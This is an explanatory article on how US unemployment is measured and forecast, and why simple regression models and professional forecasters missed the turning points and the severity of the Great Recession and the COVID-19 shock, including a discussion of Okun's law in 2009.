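# Unemployment forecasts in the Great Recession and the COVID-19 shock: why simple regression models miss turning points

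## How is unemployment forecast, and what would it mean to catch a turning point?

An unemployment forecast is an estimate of the share of the labour force that will be out of work months or years from now. Central banks use these forecasts to set interest rates, and finance ministries use them to budget for benefits and tax receipts. Forecasting is usually fairly easy, because next month's rate tends to be close to this month's. It gets hard at a turning point, the month or quarter in which unemployment stops falling and starts a sustained rise, or the reverse. Forecasters missed both of the recent severe upturns in US unemployment. The rate rose from 4.4 percent in May 2007 to 10.0 percent in October 2009 in the Great Recession, and from 3.5 to 14.8 percent in two months of 2020 in the COVID-19 shock.

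### Measuring the rate

The US unemployment figure comes from a monthly survey. Census Bureau staff ask about 60,000 households, or roughly 110,000 people, what they did in one week, usually the one that includes the 12th. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the result early the next month. Interviewers ask a fixed list of questions and never ask people whether they are unemployed. The answers determine each person's category, under rules that the BLS sets out in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*.

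Anyone aged 16 or over who did any paid work during the survey week is employed. A person without a job is unemployed if they are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks (reading job advertisements is not enough). Workers on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count as unemployed even if they are not looking, a rule that mattered a great deal in 2020. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force, and the unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force that is unemployed. In November 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.83 million unemployed people in a labour force of 171.57 million, a rate of 4.6 percent.

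Someone who stops looking for work drops out of the labour force, so the unemployment rate can fall without anybody finding a job. The survey also covers only a sample of people, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says there is a 90% chance that its count of the unemployed is within about 300,000 of what a full census would find. With today's labour force, that is a little under 0.2 percentage points on the unemployment rate, so a one-month rise of 0.1 points may be noise.

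Claims for unemployment benefits are separate from the unemployment figures. Many jobless people have run out of benefits, do not qualify or never apply. In the decade up to 2015, only about a third of the unemployed drew regular benefits. But claims data come out weekly, which makes them attractive as a predictor.

The unemployment rate rises faster than it falls. Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, dated the major swings in US unemployment between 1948 and February 2020. On average, the rate climbed by 1.9 points a year during upswings and fell by 0.9 points a year during downswings. Swings in both directions were about equally large, at 3.7 points, so the falls took about twice as long. They explain that firms lay people off in bursts, while a person who has lost a steady job tends to go through several short-lived jobs before finding another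 that lasts.

### Three simple models

Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, divide the main methods of forecasting unemployment into two families. One starts from an economic relationship such as Okun's law, the historical rule linking changes in output to opposite changes in unemployment. The other extrapolates from statistical patterns in the data. The researchers find that the best model varies with the country, the period and how far ahead the forecast is made. Three simple models are enough to follow most of the argument about turning points. Here, u(t) is the unemployment rate in month t, and F(t+h) is the forecast, made in month t, of the rate h months later.

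The no-change forecast, also called the random-walk forecast, is that the rate will stay where it is:

F(t+h) = u(t)

It needs no estimation at all, and it is the usual benchmark. A model that cannot beat it has added nothing.

An autoregression (AR) predicts a series from its own past values. The simplest version for the level of unemployment is

u(t+1) = c + φ·u(t) + s(t+1)

Here c is a constant, φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how persistent unemployment is, and s(t+1) is the shock, meaning whatever happens next month that the equation does not account for. The forecaster estimates c and φ from past data and sets future shocks to zero, their average value. With no shocks the rate drifts towards a fixed mean, m = c/(1 − φ), and the gap between the rate and that mean shrinks by the factor φ every month. After h months this gives

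F(t+h) = m + φʰ·(u(t) − m)

The third model works with monthly changes and brings in outside information:

Δu(t+1) = b·Δu(t) + g·Δx(t) + s(t+1)

Δ means "change since the month before", so Δu(t) is the latest change in the unemployment rate. The outside predictor x(t) is the number of new benefit claims per week, in millions. The coefficient b measures how much of the last change carries over into the next one, and g measures how strongly unemployment responds to a jump in claims.

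Suppose the latest rate is 5.0 percent, up from 4.8 the month before, and weekly claims have just risen by 50,000 (0.05 million). For the levels model, take φ = 0.97 and a mean of 5.7 percent, which gives c = 0.171. For the changes model, take b = 0.5 and g = 2. The predicted change for next month is then 0.5 × 0.2 for momentum plus 2 × 0.05 for claims, or 0.2 points. If claims hold steady after that, each later predicted change is half the one before.

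| Forecast from 5.0 percent | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Autoregression in levels | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Changes plus benefit claims | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The levels model's forecast keeps rising slowly towards 5.7 percent. If unemployment started at 10 percent, the forecast would fall instead, reaching 8.7 percent after a year. The changes model has no mean to return to, so its forecast settles at 5.4 percent once the momentum has faded. None of the three forecasts shows anything like a recession, partly because each assumes no further shocks.

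These coefficients are illustrative, but not far from researchers' estimates. In *Forecasting the U.S. Unemployment Rate*, Xiao, Chen and Guerard fitted a more elaborate version of the third model to monthly data from 1959 to 2019, with six months of past claims. The weight on the latest month's claims was 2.02. The six weights add up to zero, so the forecast responds directly to changes in claims but not to a steady level, high or low. In another of their models, which uses only past unemployment, the weights on the last six monthly changes add up to 0.62 in quiet periods and 0.52 after a sharp rise.

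Forecasting next year's unemployment with an outside predictor such as claims seems to require next year's claims, which nobody has yet. The example above held claims constant. Xiao and colleagues instead fitted a separate regression for each number of months ahead, using only claims figures that the forecaster would already have. A third option is to give claims their own forecasting equation, which includes past unemployment. The model is then a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of regressions that predict each of several series from the past of all of them.

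Professional forecasters generally combine models of this kind with judgement. Many published US forecasts come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly poll of economists, which Stark (2010) describes in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected an unemployment rate of 4.2 to 4.3 percent.

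### Scoring a forecast

The horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks. SPF panellists submit forecasts to the Philadelphia Fed for five quarters, plus annual averages. A method can predict unemployment well one month ahead but be useless for a government planning next year's budget, because small monthly changes can add up. Between December 2007 and October 2009, the rate never moved by more than 0.5 percentage points in a single month, yet it rose by 4.0 points in the twelve months to April 2009.

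The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, in percentage points, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* use this convention, and set the survey beside no-change and autoregressive benchmarks. To sum up many errors in one number, forecasters mostly use the root mean squared error (RMSE). With n errors e₁ to eₙ,

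RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

RMSE gives large misses extra weight because it squares each one. Four forecasts that miss by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 points have an average miss of about 0.6, but an RMSE of 1.0. A handful of recession months can therefore decide which model has the lower RMSE over several decades. That model's forecasts may simply have risen sooner once unemployment was climbing, without predicting any recession in advance.

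A fair test also has to use real-time data, the figures available when the forecast was made. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, collected snapshots of such data, which they call vintages, because revisions can change a model's forecasts. Revisions to the unemployment rate are small and come mainly from seasonal adjustment, which removes regular yearly patterns and which statisticians re-estimate as new data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the November 2008 rate at 6.7 percent in *Unemployment rates by sex, November 2008* (2008) and at 6.9 percent by February 2010 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010). It is now 6.8 percent. The February 2009 rate was first published as 8.1 percent, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Economic Indicators February, 2009* (2009), and is now 8.3 percent.

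A structural break is a lasting change in the relationships or averages that a model treats as fixed. If the mean m in the levels model moved from 5.7 to 7 percent and stayed there, that would be a location shift, a break in the average level of a series. A permanent change in φ would also be a break, but a single very large value of the shock s, with c and φ unchanged, would not. A break and a large one-time shock can look identical in the data for the first few months, and a forecaster has to act before knowing which has occurred.

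### The two recessions

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the accepted dates for US recessions. It dates the Great Recession from December 2007 to June 2009 (18 months) and the COVID-19 recession from February to April 2020 (two months). The table shows the official unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics through each recession.

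| Great Recession | Rate (%) | COVID-19 shock | Rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2007 (unemployment low) | 4.4 | February 2020 (unemployment low, recession starts) | 3.5 |
| December 2007 (recession starts) | 5.0 | March 2020 | 4.4 |
| June 2008 | 5.6 | April 2020 (unemployment peak, recession ends) | 14.8 |
| December 2008 | 7.3 | June 2020 | 11.0 |
| June 2009 (recession ends) | 9.5 | August 2020 | 8.4 |
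| October 2009 (unemployment peak) | 10.0 | December 2020 | 6.7 |
| December 2010 | 9.3 | June 2021 | 5.9 |
| December 2011 | 8.5 | December 2021 | 3.9 |

In 2020, unemployment turned in the same months as the official turning points. In the Great Recession, however, it began its sustained rise seven months before the recession officially started and kept rising for four months after it ended. The committee looks at several measures of activity, and the job market can lag well behind the others. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, payroll employment hit bottom eight months after June 2009, the official end of the recession.

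### Four different tasks

When people say that a forecaster caught or missed a recession, they can mean any of four things.

The most ambitious standard is predicting the turn in advance. The forecaster has to say, while unemployment is still flat or falling, roughly when it will start to rise. Forecasting a rise without a date is easy. The levels model above predicts a rise whenever the rate is below 5.7 percent, so it would have predicted one in every month from February 2015 to February 2020, while unemployment fell from 5.5 to 3.5 percent. The last of these predictions came just before unemployment rose, but it hardly counts as a warning because the model would have been predicting a rise for five years.

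Even recognising a turn as it happens is difficult, because the data are noisy. The unemployment rate fell to 4.4 percent in four separate months between October 2006 and May 2007, and only later figures could show that the decline had ended in the last of them. The NBER announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, when the latest published unemployment rate was already 6.5 percent. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) came sooner, four months after the February turn, but unemployment had already passed its peak. Rules that signal a recession once unemployment has risen by a set amount are meant to recognise a turn, so their record should not count as evidence that anyone can predict one.

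A forecast can also get the direction of unemployment right but the height of the peak wrong. A forecaster who said in December 2007, when the rate was 5.0 percent, that it would rise to 6 percent would have underestimated the peak by 4 points. Dupraz and colleagues found no significant relationship between how far unemployment had fallen in an expansion and how far it rose in the next contraction. The length of the expansion was no better a predictor, and three of the longest since the Second World War ended in relatively mild recessions.

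Predicting the recovery is a different problem because the forecaster already knows how high unemployment has gone, which helps predict how far it will fall. In the same study, each extra percentage point of rise went with about 1.1 extra points of fall afterwards, and the size of the rise accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the size of the fall. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from only about ten episodes. The size of the rise also leaves open how fast unemployment will fall. After October 2009, the rate took nearly six years to return to 5.0 percent, its level when the recession began. After April 2020, it fell by 8.1 points in eight months, and by July 2022 it was back at 3.5 percent.

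## How wrong were the forecasts of US unemployment in 2007–2009?

Just before the Great Recession, Federal Reserve policymakers expected unemployment to be a little under 5 percent at the end of 2009. It was 9.9 percent. By November 2008 nearly all professional forecasters accepted that the economy was in recession, but their typical forecast for the end of 2009 was still about 2 percentage points too low. Their forecasts caught up with actual unemployment during 2009, while one statistical model's forecasts went far too high.

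The most useful comparison is Murat Tasci and Caitlin Treanor's *Forecasting Unemployment in Real Time during the Great Recession* (Cleveland Fed, 2015), which compares four forecasts made with real-time data with actual unemployment. Two are professional forecasts, the SPF and the Greenbook. The Federal Reserve Board's staff prepares the Greenbook for the Fed's policy committee, and the Fed publishes it about five years later. The other two forecasts come from statistical models that use the rates at which people lose and find jobs. One, a VAR, also includes benefit claims and job vacancies. The other, FLOW-UC, estimates a slow-moving long-run trend and pulls its forecasts back towards it. In earlier research, the VAR had done well for the current and next quarter, and FLOW-UC had done well further ahead and around turning points, so both had a reasonable chance of beating the professionals.

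### Autumn 2007 to summer 2008

Unemployment averaged about 4.7 percent in the third quarter of 2007, and none of the four forecasts made that quarter showed the rise that followed. The Cleveland Fed economists don't find this surprising, because there was no clear sign of a recession yet and forecasts tend to extend recent trends.

Other forecasters did no better. In October 2007 the Fed's policymakers projected unemployment of 4.8 to 4.9 percent for the end of both 2008 and 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2007). These ranges exclude the three highest and three lowest projections. Participants in a Chicago Fed outlook symposium (2007) expected 5.0 percent for 2008. Unemployment averaged 5.8 percent in 2008 and 6.9 percent in the final quarter of that year.

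*The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011) reports that in April 2008, four months into the recession, the New York Fed's research staff forecast an unemployment rate for the end of 2009 that was 4.4 percentage points too low. This implies a forecast of about 5.5 percent. By June, Federal Reserve policymakers had raised their forecast to 5.3 to 5.8 percent, and the highest of their 17 individual projections was 6.1 percent (Federal Reserve, *Summary of Economic Projections*, 2008). The Board's staff expected 5.6 or 5.7 percent at the end of both 2008 and 2009, which was almost the same as forecasting no change from the June rate of 5.6 percent.

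The forecasts from the third quarter of 2008 are harder to excuse. The recession was more than half a year old and unemployment had been rising for over a year, yet none of the four forecasts in the Cleveland Fed comparison went above 6 percent. The SPF panel's August forecast was 5.8 percent for the end of 2008 and 6.0 percent for the third quarter of 2009, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*. The actual rate was 6.1 percent by September 2008, so it exceeded all of these forecasts before the quarter ended. The output figures available at the time partly excuse the forecasters, because they showed the economy still growing in the first half of the year.

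### After Lehman

Forecasters quickly raised their unemployment projections after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In late October, Federal Reserve policymakers projected a rate of 7.1 to 7.6 percent for the end of 2009, around 1.8 points more than in June. Fifteen of the 17 thought the risks to their unemployment projections lay on the high side, and 16 thought the uncertainty was greater than usual. The most pessimistic projection was 8.0 percent, 1.9 points below the actual rate.

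In November the SPF panel forecast an unemployment rate of 7.7 percent for the end of 2009. In December the 36 forecasters in the Livingston Survey, a twice-yearly poll, expected 7.8 percent a year later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Economic Contraction Through Middle of 2009* (2008).

A few forecasters were closer. Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to reach 9 percent by the end of 2009, as The Washington Times (2008) reported in early December. In the *FRBNY Blackbook* (2008), a confidential briefing from 12 December, the New York Fed's staff projected 9.0 percent in 2009 and a peak of 9.2 percent in 2010. The Federal Reserve Board's staff in Washington projected a peak of only 8.2 percent, at the start of 2010.

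The gap between the two Fed staffs' unemployment forecasts is odd, because the Board's staff in Washington expected output to shrink more in 2009, by 0.9 percent against 0.3 percent in New York. The Board's staff also assumed a two-year stimulus of $500 billion, while the New York staff assumed only about $45 billion of extra government spending. But according to the New York Fed, most of the disagreement about unemployment came from how job losses would show up in the data. The Board's staff assumed that employers' payrolls would shrink by 1.9 million jobs in 2009, but that employment in the household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, would fall by just 900,000.

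The New York forecast was only 0.8 points below the actual peak, but it was a little less accurate than it looks, because the New York staff had assumed a much smaller stimulus than Congress passed. If the stimulus lowered unemployment at all, they would have forecast an even lower peak had they known its size.

### The Romer and Bernstein projection

In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists about to join the Obama administration, published the most famous unemployment forecast of the period. Their chart showed the rate peaking at about 8 percent with the planned stimulus and about 9 percent without it. Congress passed a package of roughly $800 billion in February, but by October unemployment was 10.0 percent, higher than even the forecast without a stimulus.

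Comparing this chart with the outcome doesn't show how much the stimulus reduced unemployment, although opponents often cited the chart as proof that the stimulus had failed. The chart combined two estimates, one of where unemployment was heading and one of how much the stimulus would lower it, and either could have been wrong. The unemployment rate for February 2009, as first published, was 8.1 percent, already above the projected peak. The president signed the stimulus into law only in the middle of that month, and SPF panellists did not expect it to affect growth until the second quarter. So the first estimate was too low before the stimulus could have done much.

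*Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic…* (2014), a blog post by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argues that their projection was pessimistic compared with the consensus at the time. The post compares their 8 percent with the Board staff's 8.2 percent. It takes the staff to have assumed a stimulus of only about $300 billion, and calculates that with the full $800 billion they would have projected a peak of about 6.7 percent. But the New York Fed briefing puts the staff's assumption at $500 billion. The same arithmetic then gives about 7.3 percent, so Romer and Bernstein were still more pessimistic than the Board's staff, but by less. Nor were they at the pessimistic end of the range, since their 9 percent without a stimulus was close to what the New York staff expected with hardly any.

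### Catching up, and overshooting

Forecasts kept rising through early 2009. In late January the policymakers projected 8.5 to 8.8 percent for the end of the year, the business magazine CFO reported. Two weeks later the SPF panel forecast 8.9 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). That was 1.2 points higher than in November but still a full point too low. The forecast rose even though the panellists had nearly quadrupled their estimate of the stimulus, from $211 billion to $806 billion, so their view of the underlying economy must have worsened by more than the revision suggests.

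The forecasts improved a lot after the recession ended in mid-2009. The SPF did best in the Cleveland Fed comparison. Its panel expected an unemployment rate of 9.6 percent in the third quarter of 2010, according to Haver Analytics' *Forecasters Expect Return Of Positive GDP Growth This Quarter, Slow Thereafter* (2009), and the actual rate was 9.5 percent. The Greenbook and FLOW-UC forecasts were still too low, but by less than before.

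The VAR erred in the other direction, forecasting that unemployment would pass 13 percent by mid-2011, when the actual rate was about 9 percent. The Cleveland Fed economists say this is because little in the VAR pulls its forecast back toward a normal unemployment rate after a steep rise. FLOW-UC does have such a pull, which kept it from overshooting at the peak. The VAR's forecasts six to eight quarters ahead also swung widely from one quarter to the next, so a government relying on them would have had to keep changing its plans.

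The table sets the main forecasts against the outcomes. Quarterly figures are averages of the three months.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast for | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct 2007 | Fed policymakers | 2009 Q4 | 4.8–4.9 | 9.9 | +5.0 to +5.1 |
| Apr 2008 | New York Fed staff | 2009 Q4 | about 5.5 | 9.9 | +4.4 |
| Jun 2008 | Fed policymakers | 2009 Q4 | 5.3–5.8 | 9.9 | +4.1 to +4.6 |
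| Aug 2008 | SPF | 2009 Q3 | 6.0 | 9.6 | +3.6 |
| Oct 2008 | Fed policymakers | 2009 Q4 | 7.1–7.6 | 9.9 | +2.3 to +2.8 |
| Nov 2008 | SPF | 2009 Q4 | 7.7 | 9.9 | +2.2 |
| Dec 2008 | Fed Board staff (Greenbook) | Peak | 8.2 | 10.0 | +1.8 |
| Dec 2008 | New York Fed staff | Peak | 9.2 | 10.0 | +0.8 |
| Jan 2009 | Romer and Bernstein, with stimulus | Peak | about 8 | 10.0 | about +2 |
| Jan 2009 | Romer and Bernstein, no stimulus | Peak | about 9 | (stimulus passed) | – |
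| Jan 2009 | Fed policymakers | 2009 Q4 | 8.5–8.8 | 9.9 | +1.1 to +1.4 |
| Feb 2009 | SPF | 2009 Q4 | 8.9 | 9.9 | +1.0 |
| Aug 2009 | SPF | 2010 Q3 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −0.1 |
| End of recession, 2009 | Worker-flow VAR | Mid-2011 | over 13 | about 9 | about −4 |

The errors in the table shrink partly because the forecast horizon gets shorter. Forecasters estimating unemployment at the end of 2009 had to predict less far ahead in February 2009 than in 2007.

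### How unusual were the errors?

Potter compared the New York Fed staff's forecast errors with the size of past errors. Past errors implied a 70 percent chance that the staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 would be within 0.7 percentage points of the actual rate. The forecast was too low by 4.4 points, about six times that margin, which meant over 6 million more unemployed people than the staff had expected.

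The staff's forecast for output missed by more percentage points than their unemployment forecast, but by less relative to normal errors. In October 2007 they expected output to grow by 2.6 percent in 2008. By 2011 the official estimate was that it had fallen by 3.3 percent. The miss of 5.9 points was about four and a half times the 70 percent range, which was 1.3 points either way. The comparison with unemployment is rough because the unemployment forecast had a longer horizon. Output figures also change a lot after publication, and the miss would have been much smaller against the first estimates. In a reply to readers, Potter suggested that unemployment may be the best test of a forecast because statisticians hardly revise it.

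If forecast errors followed a bell curve, a miss of 4.4 points would be a six-standard-deviation event, which should almost never happen. Potter calls the bell-curve assumption erroneous. The normal range of errors was probably also too narrow, because it was based mostly on the two decades up to 2006, a calm period economists call the Great Moderation, which had only two mild recessions.

Earlier recessions are a fairer standard, but the Great Recession forecasts were bad even by comparison with those. Michael McCracken, in the St. Louis Fed's *National Economic Trends* (2009), examined the SPF's one-year-ahead forecasts for 1982 to 2008. The average squared error for unemployment was 1.95 in recessions, about four times as large as at other times. The corresponding RMSEs are about 1.4 points in recessions and 0.7 points otherwise. The SPF's August 2008 forecast for a year later was 3.6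 points too low, about two and a half times the typical recession error.

The New York Fed's staff considered outcomes worse than their central forecast, but until autumn 2008 they never put more than a 15 percent chance on a recession as deep as the one that followed. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist on one of the bank's advisory panels, saw the calculation and pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as much as in countries that went on to have depressions. Allowing for that raised the chance to about 50 percent.

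Potter blames several misjudgements about finance. The staff had found no convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, so they played down the risk of a crash. They paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage lending, and were slow to see how much problems in the banks and the wider economy would worsen each other. He thinks complacency after two stable decades lay behind these mistakes. None of them is specific to statistical models, since people who were free to override their models with judgement made them too.

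### Missing the start and underestimating the height

Until autumn 2008, most forecasters did not see that unemployment had begun a large and lasting rise. After that, they recognized the rise but underestimated how high unemployment would go.

By a rough calculation, missing the start of the rise in unemployment accounts for a little under half of the error in the Fed policymakers' October 2007 forecast, and underestimating how high unemployment would go accounts for the rest. Suppose they had known that the rise had begun, and had assumed it would be as large as the one around the 1990–91 recession, when unemployment went from 5.0 to 7.8 percent. Adding those 2.8 points to the 2007 low of 4.4 percent gives a forecast of 7.2 percent, which would have reduced their error from about 5 points to 2.7.

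How much of the error came from missing the start of the recession depends on how severe a recession forecasters would have assumed. In the ten post-war recessions before 2007, unemployment rose by about 3.2 points on average from its low to its peak. If forecasters had assumed a rise of that size, they would have predicted 7.6 percent, and missing the start would account for a little over half of the error. But the milder assumption is more realistic. The New York Fed staff expected a downturn on the scale of 1990–91 until their December 2008 forecast, when they switched to a severe one like that of 1973–75. Potter says that very few economists at government agencies and large banks expected a recession this deep, even if they assumed there would be one.

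From November 2008 on, almost all of the forecast error was in how high unemployment would rise, rather than in the timing of the recession. That month, The Bond Buyer reported, the SPF panel estimated that the recession had begun in April and would last 14 months, which correctly put its end around June 2009. But the same forecasters expected unemployment to rise by 1.1 percentage points between the end of 2008 and the end of 2009. It rose by 3.0 points, so they missed nearly two thirds of the increase.

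Underestimating the severity of the recession probably also did more damage than missing its start. Missing the start may have delayed the Fed's response, since it kept its interest rate at 2 percent from the end of April to early October 2008. But Congress and the new administration settled the size of the stimulus in early 2009, when they knew the economy was in recession and lacked a good estimate of how bad it would get.

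### Did forecasters at least recognise the recession quickly?

Stekler and Talwar (2011) defend the forecasters in *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, a study of the Wall Street Journal's monthly survey of 50 to 60 business economists. They agree that the economists did not predict the recession, but conclude that the economists identified it quickly once the economy declined sharply. Initial estimates did not show output falling until the third quarter of 2008. By October nearly everyone in the survey expected a recession lasting at least into early 2009.

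Some evidence suggests that economists recognized the downturn even earlier. The average probability the economists gave to a recession within a year rose from 38 percent in December 2007 to 64.5 percent in March 2008, when unemployment was still about 5 percent. Lundquist and Stekler (2011), in *The Forecasting Performance of Business Economists During the Great Recession*, scored 231 published statements about the economy on a scale from −1 (deep recession) to +1 (strong growth). In January 2008, one month after the official start of the recession, the average score first fell to a level that indicates a recession.

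The economists didn't stick to this view. Their average score for statements about the future rose from −0.88 in March 2008 to −0.10, close to neutral, in April. Lundquist and Stekler say that forecasters sometimes reacted too quickly to news that reversed their earlier opinions. Economists in the Wall Street Journal survey also became less pessimistic. In April 2008, 30 of them expected output to fall in the current quarter. In September only three did, though that was the first quarter in which output fell, according to the figures of the time. Stekler and Talwar suggest that many may have expected a mild recession like that of 2001, or hoped that tax rebates and lower interest rates would prevent one.

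Forecasters recognized the downturn in October 2008, which was prompt judged by output but about ten months late for anyone trying to forecast unemployment. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) noted that the number of jobs on employers' payrolls had fallen every month since December 2007. By October 2008, unemployment had risen from 5.0 to 6.5 percent.

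Recognising the recession did not fix the unemployment forecasts. In November 2008, 96 percent of a National Association for Business Economics panel said that a recession had begun, according to CFO, yet the panel expected unemployment of 7.5 percent at the end of 2009. Forecasters also underestimated the fall in output. In December 2008, the Wall Street Journal's economists thought that output was shrinking at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in a quarter that was nearly over. The figure available three months later was 6.3 percent. In *Forecasting the Downturn of the Great Recession* (2013), the journal version of their study, Stekler and Talwar say that forecasters did not immediately recognise how severe the decline was. The defence that forecasters recognised the recession therefore holds from October 2008, but it does little to excuse their unemployment forecasts.

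Sahm (2015), in *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession*, defends the Board's staff on different grounds. She argues that interest-rate decisions depend less on growth than on how far output is below what the economy could produce. The staff's December 2008 forecasts of that shortfall for the end of 2009 and 2010 were fairly close to later estimates. But this makes their unemployment forecast more puzzling, because they expected unemployment to peak at 8.2 percent despite having a roughly accurate idea of how weak the economy would be at the end of 2009.

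## Why did unemployment rise more in 2009 than the fall in output implied?

A good forecast of output does not guarantee a good forecast of unemployment. Many forecasters predict output first and then use Okun's law to estimate the change in unemployment. In 2009, US output ended the year about where it had started, which under Okun's law implied a rise in unemployment of about 1.5 percentage points, but the actual rise was 3.0 points. Later revisions to the output figures and the normal delay before firms cut jobs explain part of the difference. In Germany, output fell further than in the United States but unemployment hardly changed, so Okun's law overpredicted the rise.

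### The rule as a regression

In its simplest form, Okun's law is

Δu(t) = a − k·y(t) + s(t)

Here Δu(t) is the change in the unemployment rate over year t, y(t) is the growth of output in percent, and s(t) is the part of the change in unemployment that output growth does not account for. Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2016), in *Okun's Law*, used US data for 1948 to 2013 and estimated a at 1.32 and k at 0.40. With these estimates, unemployment holds steady when output grows by 1.32/0.40, or 3.3 percent a year, because the economy's capacity grows too. Each percentage point of growth below that rate adds 0.4 points to the unemployment rate. The rule of thumb rounds these numbers to trend growth of 3 percent and a coefficient of one half, hence "two to one".

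The coefficient is well below one because firms that lose sales cut hours, and get less work out of each hour, before they dismiss anyone. They delay dismissals because hiring and training replacements later would be expensive. In quarterly data, Ball and colleagues found that a 1 percent shortfall in output goes with a 0.67 percent shortfall in employment. Some people also leave the labour force when jobs are scarce, so each 1 percent shortfall in employment adds only 0.73 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.73 gives a coefficient of about 0.49. The coefficient will therefore change if employers or workers start to respond differently to a slump.

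Mary Daly and Bart Hobijn applied the rule to 2009 in the San Francisco Fed's *Okun's Law and the Unemployment Surprise of 2009* (2010). Output was almost flat while its trend rose by 3 percent, so the rule implied that unemployment would rise by half that, or 1.5 percentage points. The actual rise was twice as large. The regression above predicts a rise of only 1.3 points, and its typical error is only about 0.6. By the end of the year, the gap between unemployment and what the rule implied was the largest since the data began in 1949.

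By the summer of 2009, economists had noticed that unemployment was rising more than the fall in output implied. In The Week's *The jobless recovery has begun*, Brad DeLong compared 2009 with the Obama administration's forecast. He estimated that output would be about 1.2 percent lower than forecast, which should have added 0.5 or 0.6 percentage points to unemployment. Unemployment was on course to be at least 1.5 points higher than forecast. On these numbers, the error in the output forecast caused a little over a third of the error in the unemployment forecast, and the assumed relationship between output and unemployment caused the rest.

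David Altig of the Atlanta Fed got a similar result in Macroblog's *Unemployment rate* (2009). He fitted a line through the earlier post-war recessions and found that the fall in output reported by July 2009 implied an unemployment rate of about 7 percent. The actual rate was 9.5 percent. Altig called this a puzzle but warned that statisticians might later revise output down.

### Productivity

Total output is the number of workers, times the hours each works, times output per hour. If employment falls unusually far for a given fall in output, hours per worker or output per hour must be higher than usual. San Francisco Fed economists found that hours per worker had fallen about as much as in past recessions. They also found that people were leaving the labour force quickly in 2009, which held the unemployment rate down, and that errors in counting jobs could not explain the gap. The remaining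 explanation was output per hour, which was far above its normal range for an economy so far below trend.

Firms may have dismissed their least productive workers and got more out of the rest. A longer-run change may also have contributed. *Shocks and Adjustments* (Daly, Fernald and colleagues, 2017) found that US firms had gradually shifted from cutting hours to cutting staff when business was bad. Productivity used to fall in recessions but now tends to rise.

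If so, a coefficient fitted to older data would be too small. Ball and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this. Using deviations from trend, they get a coefficient of 0.48 up to early 2003 and 0.78 afterwards. They still consider a constant coefficient a good approximation, because letting it change raises the share of variation explained only from 87 to 89 percent. But a rule that fits 65 years well on average can still fail in the recession a forecaster needs to predict. Forecasters could not have used the higher coefficient in 2008 anyway, because the estimate relies heavily on data from the Great Recession itself.

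A weakness of the productivity explanation is that statisticians calculate productivity by dividing output by hours worked, so if they overstate output, they overstate productivity by the same percentage.

### Revised output and slow layoffs

Early estimates greatly overstated output. The first estimate showed a fall of 0.2 percent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2008, but by 2015 the estimated fall was 2.7 percent, according to the Cleveland Fed. Daly, Fernald and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting Deviations from Okun's Law*, argue that part of the apparent breakdown in Okun's law disappears once the revised data are used. They look at output per person of working age, which had fallen by less than 2 percent in the March 2009 figures and by almost 4 percent in the December 2013 figures. Most of the revision came from sources that arrive late, such as Census surveys and tax returns.

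The table applies the two-to-one rule, with trend growth of 3 percent, to both sets of output figures. Revisions for the year to the end of 2009 were small, so growth is about zero in both.

| Year to | Growth, first published (%) | Implied rise in unemployment (points) | Growth, revised (%) | Implied rise in unemployment (points) | Actual rise (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 Q4 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −2.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
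| 2009 Q4 | about 0 | 1.5 | about 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Both years | – | 3.1 | – | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The revisions cut the rule's error over the two years combined from 2 points to about three quarters of a point, but the error for 2009 alone is still 1.5 points. With the revised figures, unemployment rose less in 2008 than the rule implied, so part of the jump in 2009 looks like a late response to the collapse in output the year before.

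Such a delay is normal. Daly and colleagues plotted output growth against the change in unemployment for the recessions that began in 1973, 1990, 2001 and 2007. Each time, the points trace a loop around the average line, because output falls first and unemployment is still rising quickly when output starts to recover. On revised data, the loop for the Great Recession looks much like the one after 1973. They conclude that Okun's law held about as well as it always had.

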